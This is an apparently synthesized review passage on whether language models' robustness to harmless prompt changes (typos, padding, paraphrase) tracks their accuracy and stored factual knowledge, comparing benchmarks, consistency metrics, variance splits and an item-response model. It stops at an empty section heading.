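# Whether robustness in language models can be separated from the knowledge the model contains

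## What do robustness and knowledge mean when a language model is tested?

A language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and generates more text in reply. A model is robust if its answer stays the same when the prompt changes in ways a human reader would consider irrelevant, such as a misspelling, a stray space or a different wording of the same question. Models often give the right name or number for one wording and a wrong one for another. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these failures. Some see them as gaps in knowledge or skill, and expect a model that had mastered the material to answer consistently however the question was worded. Others see robustness as a separate property, in which two models with the same knowledge can differ. If the second view is right, a developer who reports only how often a model is correct has left out how robust it is.

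Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, or items, each with a reference answer. The tester puts every item to the model, compares the replies with the reference answers and reports accuracy, the share of replies that are correct. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice; others take free-form answers, which a second language model often marks. Testers usually use only one wording per item and report an average over all items, so readers cannot tell which items the model answered correctly or whether a different wording would have changed the result.

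### Kinds of perturbation

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a question about pop music whose answer is Oasis. A tester might put it to a model in four forms:

- Original: Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?
- With typos: Which famuos band played thier first gig at the Boardwalk club?
- Padded: """""Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"""""
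- Paraphrased: What well-known group gave its first concert at the Boardwalk club?

A change to the original is called a perturbation. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from Meta, sorts perturbations into four groups. Word manipulation covers typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to both ends of the prompt, by default five characters at each end. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing rewords the question. The default typo setting alters more of the text than the example above, because the software selects each word for a typo with a probability of one half.

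All of this assumes that the perturbation preserves the meaning. Brittlebench requires that the expected answer stay the same and that the information needed to reach it remain. A language model acting as judge found five violations in 2,400 cases drawn from the four riskiest kinds of word manipulation. These typically involved damage to a phrase essential to the question's logic, such as "greater than". For paraphrases, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to check that both wordings request the same information and another to check that each wording implies the other. It discards any paraphrase that fails either check.

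*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) takes a more mathematical approach. It defines a distance *d* between the original text *x* and the changed text *x′* and admits only changes with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where ε is the largest distance allowed. Whether a change counts as small therefore depends on how distance is measured. If it is counted in characters, a typo is a tiny change and a paraphrase a huge one, while a distance based on meaning would put both close to the original. Since no single scale of size fits all perturbations, a model's robustness to one kind need not carry over to another.

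### Three senses of robustness

Even with the perturbations fixed, researchers use the word for three different things.

One meaning of robustness is output consistency, or giving the same answer across variants of an item. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, count an item as robust only if the model's outputs agree under every variant, and they report the share of items that pass. This measure does not use the reference answer.

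Robustness can also mean staying correct. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* defines it as the ability to preserve correct behaviour under small changes. A natural measure is the share of items that the model gets right in every wording.

In the last sense, a model is robust if it loses little average accuracy when the wording is perturbed. The accuracy drop is its accuracy on the original wordings minus its accuracy on the perturbed ones.

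These can come apart badly. Suppose three models answer ten questions, each in an original wording and in one paraphrase:

| | Right on original | Right on paraphrase | Same answer to both | Right on both | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 points |
| Model B | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 points |
| Model C | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 20 points |

Model A repeats the same wrong answer on eight questions, so it is perfectly consistent and has no accuracy drop, but it is nearly useless. Model B loses two correct answers under paraphrase and gains two others, so its average accuracy does not change. Model C has the largest accuracy drop of the three but is most often right whichever wording it gets. Either A or C could be called the most robust, depending on the measure.

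Real tests contain cases like Model A. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested models on fill-in-the-blank statements that worded the same fact in different ways. For comparison, it included a rule that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. The rule was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. The language model BERT-large was 48.1% accurate on the standard wordings, but its answers agreed in only 61.1% of pairs of wordings.

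Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across 34 models and six multiple-choice benchmarks in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.79 among larger models. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the weakest models repeat an answer because they understand little of the question. But six of the weakest models may simply have each chosen the same option number every time, which would explain why their scores are almost identical on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%.

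Model B also has a counterpart in Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model that Faghih and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wordings and when they took the most frequent result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) across each question's wordings. Yet the two results differed on 23% of the questions. Because gains and losses can cancel out in overall accuracy, Romanou and colleagues also report within-item variance, where they do not. This is the part of the variation in correctness that comes from the model getting the same item right in one variant and wrong in another.

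Some definitions combine several senses of robustness. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as maintaining "performance, consistency, and reliability" and expresses it as one formula. Users may set the formula's weights, so two people can follow the definition and measure different things.

Researchers were scoring robustness separately from accuracy before the current dispute. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 models on seven kinds of measure, with accuracy and robustness in separate columns. HELM's robustness score takes the worst result on each item over a set of mild changes, such as misspellings and altered capitals, which puts it in the staying-correct family. Accuracy and robustness correlated strongly, but the most accurate model was not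 always the most robust. On a set of questions about stories, one model's score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% under these changes.

A year later Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, perturbed the instruction that states the task and left the individual question alone. They worked at four levels: characters, words, whole sentences (appending "and true is true", for instance) and meaning. Their score was the performance drop rate, which *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) took up as a general robustness measure:

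performance drop rate = 1 − (score with the perturbed prompt ÷ score with the original prompt)

The rate is relative, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% and a fall from 40% to 30% both count as 25%, although the first is 20 points and the second is 10. By this measure, Vicuna-13B lost 69% of its performance on average and UL2 lost 8%. Both models are long obsolete, but later benchmarks kept a separate column for robustness.

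### Capability and stored knowledge

"What a model knows" can mean what it can do or which facts it holds. Capability is what a model can do on a kind of task, and accuracy is the usual estimate of it. Stored knowledge is narrower and consists of the facts a model can supply from its parameters, without being given a document.

Tests differ in how much knowledge they require of the model. In a sentiment test, the model labels a film review in the prompt as positive or negative, and the review contains everything it needs except knowledge of the language. A trivia question doesn't include the answer, so the model has to supply the fact itself. Two models can score almost the same on one test and very differently on another that depends more on stored facts. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3 32B scored 94.0% and 94.2% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, but 38.3%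 and 4.2% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

HELM also tested knowledge and reasoning separately, whereas many popular benchmarks mix the two. To test knowledge, Liang and colleagues had models complete bare statements such as "The capital of France is", which require as little reading and reasoning skill as possible. They tested reasoning partly with abstract symbols, where knowing facts doesn't help.

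Evidence about capability is therefore only indirect evidence about stored knowledge. A model that misreads a review because of a typo has not lost a fact. If robustness closely tracked accuracy on sentiment tests, that would support the view that robustness comes with mastery of a task, but it would be weak evidence about whether a model consistently recalls the facts it holds firmly.

### Two definitions of holding a fact

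For facts themselves, Calderon and colleagues give two definitions based only on behaviour, so that they apply even to models whose inner workings are secret. They ask a model each question *q* eight times and compute a grade *g*(*q*), the number of correct replies divided by the number of correct and incorrect replies. The model passes a question if its grade is above one half.

A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that imitate the text from which it probably learned the fact. In one task, the model has to continue a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer. In the other, a plain question replaces the passage's final sentence. A model *knows* a fact if it correctly answers all four questions given without the passage. These are a direct question and a reversed one, each phrased in two ways. For example, if the article names the band before the club,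 the direct question is which club Oasis first played, and the reversed question is which band first played there.

Calderon and colleagues chose this asymmetry deliberately. They reason that a single success in a helpful context is enough to show that a model stores a fact, whereas true recall should not depend on the phrasing or direction of the question. They class a fact that a model encodes but does not know as a recall failure, and they found many of these failures even in leading models.

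Requiring success "in all of them" makes some robustness part of the definition of knowledge. But the four questions contain no typos or padding, so a model can know a fact in this sense and still answer wrongly when five quotation marks are added. The model also doesn't have to be perfectly consistent, since five correct replies out of eight are enough to pass. In one respect, the definition requires more than robustness to perturbations, because reversing a question changes the correct answer from the club to the band.

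Under "right in at least one", lucky guesses can count as knowledge. Someone who guesses at random among four options, separately for each of six wordings, will be right at least once about 82% of the time. Elazar and colleagues' trivial rule, which uses no facts about any particular subject, still found 23.2% of the answers in at least one wording. Calderon and colleagues limit the problem by using free-form answers, choosing facts that are hard to guess and requiring a majority of replies to be right. Studies that count any success across paraphrases probably overestimate hidden knowledge somewhat.

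### Three readings of the claim

The claim that robustness cannot be separated from knowledge can now be put more exactly. It has three readings, which need different evidence.

The claim that robustness cannot be separated from knowledge can be read as a definition, in which knowing something means answering robustly. Calderon and colleagues do not count a fact as known if a model gives it in one phrasing and misses it in another, so under their definition the claim is true for the wordings they test, and no experiment could produce a counterexample. If knowing a fact only means encoding it, the claim is false, because a model may encode a fact and still answer inconsistently. Experiments are still needed to find out how many facts are encoded but not known in Calderon and colleagues' sense, and whether models that answer correctly under a few clean wordings also do so under messy ones.

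The claim can be read as a correlation, in which robustness and accuracy rise together across tasks and models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues defend a strong version, in which robustness emerges once a model masters a task, while Romanou and colleagues call robustness "a distinct axis of model behavior". Both may be partly right, because a model can be more robust on easy tasks than on hard ones while two models with equal accuracy on the same task still differ in robustness. The pattern also depends on the definition of robustness, since the small models in Lunardi and colleagues' study break it if robustness means only giving the same answer.

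The causal reading, the most demanding, holds that neither robustness nor knowledge can change without the other. Even a near-perfect correlation would not establish this, because larger models with more training might gain both for separate reasons. Testing it directly requires an intervention. One could train a model on reworded questions and check whether its answers become more consistent while the facts it encodes stay the same, or add facts and check whether the model recalls them consistently. A single clean case of one property changing without the other would refute the causal reading, but it could still be true that ordinary training usually changes both together.

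## How closely does robustness follow task performance?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make the fullest case that robustness comes with mastery of a task. They argue that researchers who study robustness tend to pick hard benchmarks, because models still fail there, and then treat the inconsistency they find as a trait of the model. But a model might be inconsistent only because the task is too hard for it. If so, the same model should answer consistently on an easy task, which few researchers had checked.

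### Nine models, six tests, 24 configurations

The study covers nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from six families. The six tests run from nearly solved to very hard:

| Test | What the model has to do | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Label a film review positive or negative | 97% | 95–97% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 92% | 88–94% |
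| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 76% | 70–84% |
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two replies | 73% | 67–78% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder exam questions | 61% | 50–80% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 45% | 34–68% |

From each test the researchers drew 100 items, and they put every item to every model in 24 configurations. A configuration combines four settings:

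- the template, which is the fixed instruction around each item, in its original wording or in a paraphrase
- two or four worked examples before the question
- no noise, another character (such as a tab) in place of every space, or random characters at the beginning and end of the prompt
- a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6, where temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words

That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 configurations, 14,400 answers per model and 129,600 answers in total. The models had to reply with only the final answer. Robustness here means strict output consistency, so a model fails an item if even one of its 24 replies differs from the others. Performance is the model's average accuracy over the same 24 configurations.

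Some of these choices probably made the models look steadier than they would in ordinary use. The paraphrase changed only the template, which is milder than rewording the questions. Every configuration also included worked examples, which tend to make a model less sensitive to wording. A temperature above zero has the opposite effect, because a model can then give different replies to the same prompt, so part of the measured inconsistency doesn't come from changes to the prompt.

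### The link with performance

Plotting robustness against performance gives 54 data points, one for each model on each test. A straight line fitted to them accounts for 92.4% of the variance in robustness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.96. The slope is 1.05, so accuracy that is 10 points higher goes with robustness that is about 10.5 points higher.

On IMDB, where the models were 95–97% accurate, all 24 replies agreed on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this with a random baseline, which is how often 24 independent replies would all agree if each were as likely to be right as the model is on average. At 97% accuracy the baseline is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%, and across the IMDB models it ranges from 33% to 54%. On BoolQ, the models' agreement was 63 points above the baseline on average. Below about 80% accuracy the baseline is practically zero. The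 baseline assumes that a model's errors fall at random across configurations, which is questioned in the next section.

The researchers also checked whether one kind of change caused most of the drop in accuracy. They used an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in correctness each setting explains. About 70% of the effects were not statistically significant, and the largest explained about 0.5% of the variation. They conclude that the perturbations act as interchangeable noise. But this analysis measures effects on average accuracy, where gains and losses can cancel out. Any of the perturbations may still change many individual answers, even though none is systematically harder than the others.

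It is less clear how much the 92.4% reveals about models. Going by the published accuracies, about 87% of the variation in performance among the 54 points is between tests, and only 13% is between models on the same test. The line therefore mainly shows that every model answers hard tests inconsistently. The researchers set out to show this, but we can learn little from it about whether the better of two models on a given test is also the more robust.

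In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on ten datasets of questions and writing tasks about tables. They gave the models each table in 35 forms: seven text formats, such as JSON and HTML, each either plain or with one of four rearrangements, such as shuffled rows. Their robustness score for an item is 1 minus the gap between its best and worst scores across the 35 forms.

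The 2026 study reports a correlation of 0.91 between robustness and performance. This appears to be a correlation across models, since the overall scores of the 14 models, each averaged over the ten datasets, give the same figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 0.50 for performance and 0.70 for robustness, while Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.35 and 0.49. The datasets show the same pattern. On WikiTableQuestions, most models scored between 80% and 90% for performance, and robustness was around 75%. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, performance was around 40% and robustness around 50%.

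A correlation across models is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because we would also expect one if robustness were a general trait that stronger models have more of, which is close to the view Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reject. *The Mighty ToRR* itself interprets the same data more pessimistically, describing "strikingly brittle behavior" even in the leading models of the time.

### The same trend in other studies

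Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves and removed randomness from the models' replies. They found that models with higher ordinary accuracy generally get a larger share of questions right in every wording. Five of their models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen-3, were 94–95% accurate on the GSM8K word problems. Each got 15–17% of the questions right in some wordings and wrong in others, so models that performed equally well were also nearly equally robust, much as the theory predicts.

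The same level of accuracy came with greater robustness on MATH-500, though, which is a set of competition problems. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3 14B were both 94.4% accurate, and their results were mixed on only 8% and 6% of the questions. The sample was small, at 152 problems, but it suggests that accuracy alone does not determine how robust a model is, even on tasks it does well. Paraphrasing may affect GSM8K problems more because they are written as short stories.

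Among weak models the trend can disappear or reverse, as it did for the smaller models that Lunardi and colleagues tested. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports no clear positive correlation between consistency and accuracy on clinical questions. Llama 3.2 was the most accurate model on most of the datasets, at 49–65%, but its consistency was middling, at 0.77–0.81. Gemma 2 was highly consistent but not accurate. The paper's conclusion that consistency and accuracy are independent goes too far, because the theory is about models that have mastered a task, and a model that gets at most 65% of the questions right has not mastered them.

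### Why an easy question might be easy in any wording

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' explanation is that questions that are plainly easy for a model "are easy regardless of how they are presented". An odd character or an unfamiliar phrase can cause a model to fail a question it could barely answer, while a more capable model can still answer it correctly.

An older study, *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), supplies a plausible link in this chain. The researchers wrote 12 prompt templates for each of four datasets and measured a model's sensitivity on an item as the share of template pairs in which one template gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. A model that is right under 11 of the 12 templates has 11 mixed pairs out of 66, which gives a sensitivity of 0.17. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test, they also recorded the probability that the model gave to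 its preferred option, averaged over the templates. In all three models they examined, this confidence fell as sensitivity rose.

If a model gives option B a probability of 95%, a typo has to shift the probabilities a long way before the model picks another option. If B has 40% and C has 38%, almost any change to the prompt could change the answer. But a model that is confident in a misconception will repeat it however the question is worded, so confidence explains why answers stay consistent better than it explains why they stay correct.

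Zhuo and colleagues also compared easier and harder open-ended requests, with a stronger model grading the replies from 0 to 1. They measured the effect of rewording a request against the average difference in quality between replies from Llama 3 8B and the much larger Llama 3 70B. On AlpacaEval, the easier set, the two models' scores differed by an average of 0.17, while rewording the request changed the score by only 0.01 to 0.04. On Arena Hard, the harder set, the average difference between the models was 0.28, and rewording changed the score by nearly as much, 0.25 to 0.27.

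Yet their programming test was a clear exception. GPT-4o was the most accurate model, at 80%, but its sensitivity was 0.15. Llama 3 70B was 71% accurate, with a sensitivity of 0.07. Zhuo and colleagues describe this as a choice between "unstable geniuses" and "stable mediocrities". They found that Llama 3 70B tended to fail the hard problems under every template, while GPT-4o could often solve a hard problem under some templates but not others.

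These models are long out of date, but the pattern suggests a refinement of the theory. As models improve, they may go from never answering a question correctly to sometimes answering it correctly, and then to always doing so. A model in the middle stage is more capable than one that is never right, but less consistent. The results of Faghih and colleagues fit this. The gap between ordinary accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording was widest for models of intermediate accuracy and narrower for the strongest ones.

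### Prompts that score well are also steadier

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for the same link among prompts. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and had a model write ten variants of each. Some variants reworded the instruction or changed its style. Others buried it in irrelevant background, made it vaguer or filled it with typos. A second model, Qwen-plus, responded to all 132,000 prompts, and a third graded the responses from 1 to 100. For each instruction the researchers then computed the mean and the standard deviation of its 11 scores. The best-fitting line was:

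mean score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

On this line, an instruction whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 averages about 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 averages about 72. The line accounts for 70% of the variance in the means. Qwen-plus wrote every response, so differences between models cannot explain the pattern. Some instructions are apparently easier for the model in any form, as the difficulty theory implies.

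The method has weaknesses. A vaguer instruction asks for something slightly different, so a different response is not always a failure. The grading model was also given all 11 responses together and instructed to use the full range of scores and to score even slightly different responses differently. This may have exaggerated the spread.

Xie and colleagues interpret their correlation differently, calling sensitivity "a fundamental dimension of model capability that warrants explicit reporting". They also tried to reduce sensitivity with a program that rewrites prompts by adding technical terms and explicit directions. On coding tasks, the mean score rose from 77 to 83 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. On creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean also fell, from 79 to 73. Responses to health questions also became steadier and slightly worse.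 Because the rewriting makes requests more specific, it doesn't test robustness to harmless changes. It does show that responses can become steadier without getting better, despite the strong correlation across instructions.

### Equal performance, unequal robustness

Task difficulty does not fully explain robustness, because two models with nearly the same accuracy on the same test can differ widely in robustness. In the data of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differ by about one point in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger one is robust on 78% of the items and the smaller one on 56%. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in sampling 100 items. On MMLU, the two models are six points apart in accuracy and 40 points apart in robustness, while the fitted line would predict a robustness gap of about six points.

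A less accurate model can be more robust. On BoolQ, Llama 4 Scout was six points less accurate than gpt-oss-20b but nearly 20 points more robust. At Scout's accuracy of 88%, the random baseline is about 5%. Scout exceeded that baseline by 70.4 points, so its robustness must have been about 75%.

The researchers acknowledge that models can differ in their inherent robustness, but they call the effect modest next to the overall trend. That is true across their tests, where average accuracy ranges from 45% to 97%. But the effect may matter more to a developer choosing a model for a single task, because the candidates may be equally accurate on it, and then the overall trend doesn't help to tell them apart.

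Robustness can also change within a single model while performance barely changes. Zhuo and colleagues added worked examples to the prompts for four Qwen1.5 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Accuracy barely improved, but the models became noticeably less sensitive to the prompt template, with most of the change coming from the first example. So the format of a prompt can produce some of the robustness that the theory attributes to mastery.

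### What follows for testing, and for knowledge

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues recommend that researchers put less effort into measuring and improving robustness separately, since it should improve on its own as performance on a task approaches its ceiling. They also recommend that developers place more trust in models on tasks the models have mastered, including old tasks that researchers abandoned as solved without showing that models were robust on them. But their own results show some inconsistency even on a mastered task. For 6% to 19% of the IMDB reviews, at least one of the 24 configurations changed the answer.

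The first recommendation also leaves out another use for varied prompts. In *The Mighty ToRR*, the ranking of the models depended heavily on the table format. Testing 50 items in two formats ranked the models about as reliably as testing 100 items in one. Testers therefore have a reason to vary the prompt even if they only want to measure accuracy.

The study left out closed models because of their cost and used only light changes that preserve meaning. Its authors warn that the results may not extend to adversarial attacks, in which someone designs the input to make the model fail, or to tasks in which a model uses tools such as a search engine.

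The models may also have seen some of the test items in training, since IMDB dates from 2011 and BoolQ from 2019. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reply that models should then do better on the original form of a memorised item than on altered forms, and that they saw little sign of this. But the paraphrase changed only the template, so a model that had memorised a review's label could still give that label under a new instruction, and would then look both accurate and robust.

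The largest gap is that neither this study nor the one by Faghih and colleagues includes a test of factual recall that the models had mastered. This study measures task performance, and the two tests that the models had nearly mastered, IMDB and BoolQ, supply the relevant text in the prompt. MMLU and GPQA depend more on stored facts, but they mix recall with reasoning, and the models averaged only 76% and 45% on them. SimpleQA, which Faghih and colleagues used, comes closer to a pure test of recall, but even their best model, GPT-4.1, was far from mastering it. On 30% of the questions, GPT-4.1 answered correctly under some wordings but not others.

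## How much of that link comes from the way robustness is scored?

Part of the link between accuracy and robustness is arithmetic. A model that never makes a mistake cannot answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, so any score that counts such changes has to improve as accuracy approaches 100%. At lower accuracy, how much accuracy determines the result depends on the score, and one reasonable score can improve while another gets worse on the same answers.

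### What accuracy forces and what it leaves open

Two models, A and B, could both score 80% on a test with 24 variants of every item. Model A gets every variant right on 80% of the items and every variant wrong on the rest. Model B has an independent 80% chance of being right each time it answers, whatever the item, so it gets all 24 variants right on only about 0.5% of the items (0.8²⁴). An accuracy of 80% is therefore compatible with very different levels of robustness.

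There is less room near the ceiling. With 100 items in 24 variants, a model gives 2,400 answers, and at 99% accuracy 24 of them are wrong. Those errors do the most damage if each falls on a different item, and even then 76 items remain right in every variant. At 97% accuracy there are 72 errors, which can spoil at most 72 items and leave 28 intact. For any number of variants *K*:

share of items right in all *K* variants ≥ 1 − *K*(1 − accuracy)

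The same share cannot be higher than the accuracy. For 24 variants, this gives the following limits, with model B's result (errors scattered at random) for comparison:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible share right in all 24 | Share if errors are random | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 76% | 79% | 99% |
| 97% | 28% | 48% | 97% |
| 95.8% | 0% | 36% | 95.8% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% | 90% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.5% | 80% |

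Accuracy guarantees a minimum level of robustness only when it is above about 95.8%. In the six tests that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used, models reached that accuracy only on IMDB, and their robustness there was far above the minimum. So the guaranteed minimum explains little of the paper's result.

The limit depends heavily on the number of variants. A model with 97% accuracy must get at least 88% of questions right in every wording if each question has four variants, but with 34 variants there is no guaranteed minimum. "Right in every wording" is therefore a much harder standard in some studies than in others.

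Very low accuracy also makes results consistent. A model with 1% accuracy across all 24 variants must get at least 76% of the items wrong in every variant. If a robustness score rewards consistent results, whether right or wrong, both very good and very bad models will tend to score well.

### The same answers, two conclusions

A second piece of arithmetic explains how studies can disagree even when their data look alike. Give every correct answer a 1 and every wrong answer a 0. If a model's accuracy is *a*, the variance of these scores is *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.16 at 80% and only 0.0099 at 99%. Now let *p* be the share of an item's variants that the model gets right. The variance splits into two parts:

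between-item variance = average of (*p* − *a*)² = (average of *p*²) − *a*²

within-item variance = average of *p*(1 − *p*) = *a* − (average of *p*²)

When we add the between-item and within-item variances, the average of *p*² cancels and leaves *a* − *a*², which is *a*(1 − *a*). All of model A's variance is between items, because its *p* is always 1 or 0, while nearly all of model B's is within items.

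*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this split to separate the effect of rerunning a model from the effect of choosing particular questions. Romanou and colleagues apply it to perturbations. Their brittleness score is the within-item variance divided by the total variance.

Within-item variance can never exceed *a*(1 − *a*), so it has to shrink as a model approaches perfect accuracy, but its share of the total variance doesn't have to. Suppose an older model is always right on 70 of 100 items, always wrong on 10, and right on half the variants of the other 20. A newer model is always right on 96 items and right on half the variants of the other four.

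| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 98% |
| Items always right or always wrong | 80% | 96% |
| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.0196 |
| Within-item variance | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Within-item share | 31% | 51% |

The newer model is much more robust by the count of steady items but more brittle by the within-item share. Both figures are correct, because the count reflects how often a user will meet an inconsistent answer, while the share measures how much of the model's remaining unreliability comes from inconsistency.

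The two main studies in this dispute score robustness differently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues count items with unanimous answers and conclude that robustness comes with mastery. Romanou and colleagues report shares of the variance and find that more than half of it on MMLU and GPQA is within items. They call this a "saturation effect", in which models have reached similar competence and now differ mainly in robustness.

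That reading is plausible for MMLU but doubtful for GPQA, on which the models in the other study averaged only 45%. Very hard questions can also produce a high within-item share, because if a model guesses afresh in each variant, nearly all its variance will be within items. Even if every model had a large share, that wouldn't show that robustness differs between models, because they might all be equally brittle.

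The share also includes ordinary randomness. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their figure as an upper limit on the effect of perturbations. This may matter a good deal for models whose replies to the same prompt vary. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, randomness in the models' answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions.

### A baseline that is easy to beat

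Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use accuracy to the power of 24 as their random baseline. This assumes that each model, like model B, is equally likely to get every item right, which isn't true on any real test.

Suppose a model is certain to answer half the items correctly and has a 90% chance on each variant of the others. Its accuracy is 95%, so the baseline is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. But it will be right in all 24 variants on 54% of the items (all of the easy half and 8% of the harder half). It beats the baseline by 25 points only because some items are easier than others. Any mix of difficulties has this effect, since the average of *p*²⁴ is larger than the 24th power of the average *p* unless *p* is the same for every item, in which case the two are equal.

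The comparison also favors the models, because the baseline counts only cases where every answer is correct, while the models' scores also count cases where the same mistake is repeated. When there are only two possible answers, as on IMDB and BoolQ, a model that is always wrong about an item will usually be consistent too. The 63-point margin on BoolQ therefore shows that errors cluster on particular items, not that models that have mastered a task have extra resistance to perturbations.

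### Robustness from a single ability

Suppose robustness isn't a trait at all, and a model has only one relevant property, its ability at a task. Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for exams, offers a simple way to model this:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If each variant is an independent attempt at the same item, robustness depends only on the margin between ability and difficulty:

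| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Right in all 24 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 5% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 65% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94% |

Accuracy rises by only 12 points from the first row to the last, while robustness goes from near zero to nearly complete. Anyone tracking this model through training would see robustness emerge once it had mastered the task, even though only its ability had changed.

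This supports Ashury-Tahan and colleagues in one respect, since it shows that their main trend doesn't require a separate robustness trait. But it also limits what they can infer from the trend, because the curve would look the same whether the model understood the material deeply or just had a larger margin for error on each attempt.

Treating variants as independent attempts is more reasonable for some perturbations than for others. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which concerns models that grade text, treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as noise around a fixed prompt, but a full rewording as "a new measurement instrument" that needs its own test. In the one-ability model, such a rewording might change the item's difficulty.

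The one-ability model cannot explain some results. It implies that language models with equal accuracy on the same items have equal ability and therefore equal expected robustness, and that a more accurate model is always more robust. On BoolQ, however, the two gpt-oss models have equal accuracy but different robustness, and Llama 4 Scout is less accurate than the smaller gpt-oss model but more robust. A single ability also can't explain why padding hurts one model in Brittlebench far more than another of similar accuracy.

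To fit such cases, we could give each model its own slope, a number that sets how sharply its chance of success falls as items get harder. A very steep slope gives something like model A, which is always right up to a certain difficulty and always wrong beyond it, and a nearly flat slope gives something like model B. The slope would then be a second trait, and the dispute would be over whether describing real models requires it.

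### Comparing tasks and comparing models

The trend across tests leaves open whether, on a single test, the more accurate models are also the steadier ones. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues print the data for two of the datasets in *The Mighty ToRR*, with a performance score and a robustness score for each of 14 models, but they don't report the correlation within each dataset. The correlations below are this reference's own calculations from those tables:

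| Correlation across models | All 14 models | Without the weakest | Without the three weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| FinQA | −0.11 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

On FinQA, one model accounts for the missing correlation. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy, 4%, and the highest robustness, 63%.

This happens because the robustness score depends only on the gap between an item's best and worst results. If answers are simply right or wrong, an item scores 1 when the results are the same in all 35 table formats and 0 when they are mixed. Llama 3.1 8B therefore had uniform results on 63% of the items. Its accuracy was 4%, so it can't have been right in every format on more than 4% of the items. It must have failed at least 59% of them in every format, which means that most of its robustness score comes from consistent failure.

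Without the three weakest models, the two datasets look much more alike. That is some evidence for a real trend across models that are at least moderately competent, although its strength can't be estimated precisely from 11 models with similar scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2 72B are also clear exceptions. They scored 85% and 86% on WikiTableQuestions, but their robustness was 61% and 75%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues recognise the problem of consistent failure. In an appendix, they separate the items a model always gets right from those it always gets wrong, and they find that the share it always gets right follows much the same trend. This check is useful, but that share can't exceed the model's accuracy, so the new score has a stronger built-in link to accuracy than the old one.

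In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between comparing items and comparing models. They recorded the internal activity of 16 models just before they answered, and measured how much it moved when the wording, format, context or language of a question changed. Within a model, more stable activity went with more robust answers. When Qwen2.5-7B had answered the original form of a question correctly, it got 84% of further variants right if its internal activity was stable and 66% if it was not. Across models, stability did not consistently rise with accuracy. From the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 32-billion one, average accuracy rose from 78% to 81% while the stability score fell from 0.55 to 0.48.

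### Gains and losses under rewording

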